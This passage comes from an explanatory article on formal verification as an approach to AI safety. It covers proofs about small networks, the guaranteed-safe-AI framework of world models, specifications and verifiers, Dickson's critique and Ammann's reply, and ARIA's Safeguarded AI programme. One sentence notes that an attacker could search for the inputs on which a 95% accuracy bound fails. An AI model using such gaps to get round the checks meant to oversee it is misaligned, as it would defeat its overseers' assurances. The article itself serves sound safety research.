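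Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied the approach later in 2024 to networks that learned the multiplication tables of mathematical groups. Their proofs took about 30% of the time needed to check every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. This is evidence that understanding a network can make it faster to verify, but both projects used small models and tasks with known correct answers. An accuracy bound of 95% allows failures on up to one input in twenty, and an attacker could look for those inputs.

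### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a general framework for proofs about AI systems. It combines a world model, which describes how a system's outputs affect its surroundings, with a safety specification stated in terms of that model. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit. Clark Barrett, who co-wrote the Reluplex paper, also co-wrote this one.

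In the simple tank example, the world model is the equation for the next level, the specification is a maximum level, and the proof uses two linear programs. For an AI system with internet access, the world model might have to cover other software and the people who use it.

Andrew Dickson criticised such proposals in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that a proof applies to symbols and guarantees nothing about the physical world unless the model of that world is accurate. The threats that worry people most, such as a new pathogen, involve systems too complex to model rigorously. Dickson also thought that measuring their starting conditions would be too difficult, and that AI was unlikely to remove these obstacles soon enough.

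Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 framework, replied to its critics in 2025, accepting that guarantees are relative to a world model but arguing that they can still be useful. Engineers already rely on imperfect models of bridges and aircraft, and a model can include its own uncertainty or make cautious assumptions. Developers could also restrict a system to a narrow task that people know how to model.

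Both sides therefore agree that the proof is only as reliable as the model, but they disagree about how many important risks a good enough model can cover. The closed-loop benchmarks in the previous section support Ammann's position for narrow tasks, since verifiers used known equations to prove properties of cruise control and a simulated quadrotor. The benchmarks offer little support for extending the approach to an agent on the internet, because nobody has comparable equations for its surroundings.

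AI can already help build verifiers. Two researchers used a coding agent to write Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 verification competition. A better verifier can shorten the search for a proof, but people still have to decide whether the world model is accurate and whether the specification matches what they want.

The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed this approach with £59 million for a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed. The programme initially aimed to build tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs, and to test them in areas such as energy networks, where engineers already have equations for the system and limits it must respect. The transformer proofs that Rezazadeh and Davoodi published in 2026 cover image classifiers with at most 49 tokens, so a guarantee for a system containing a large language model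 currently has to come from the components around it.
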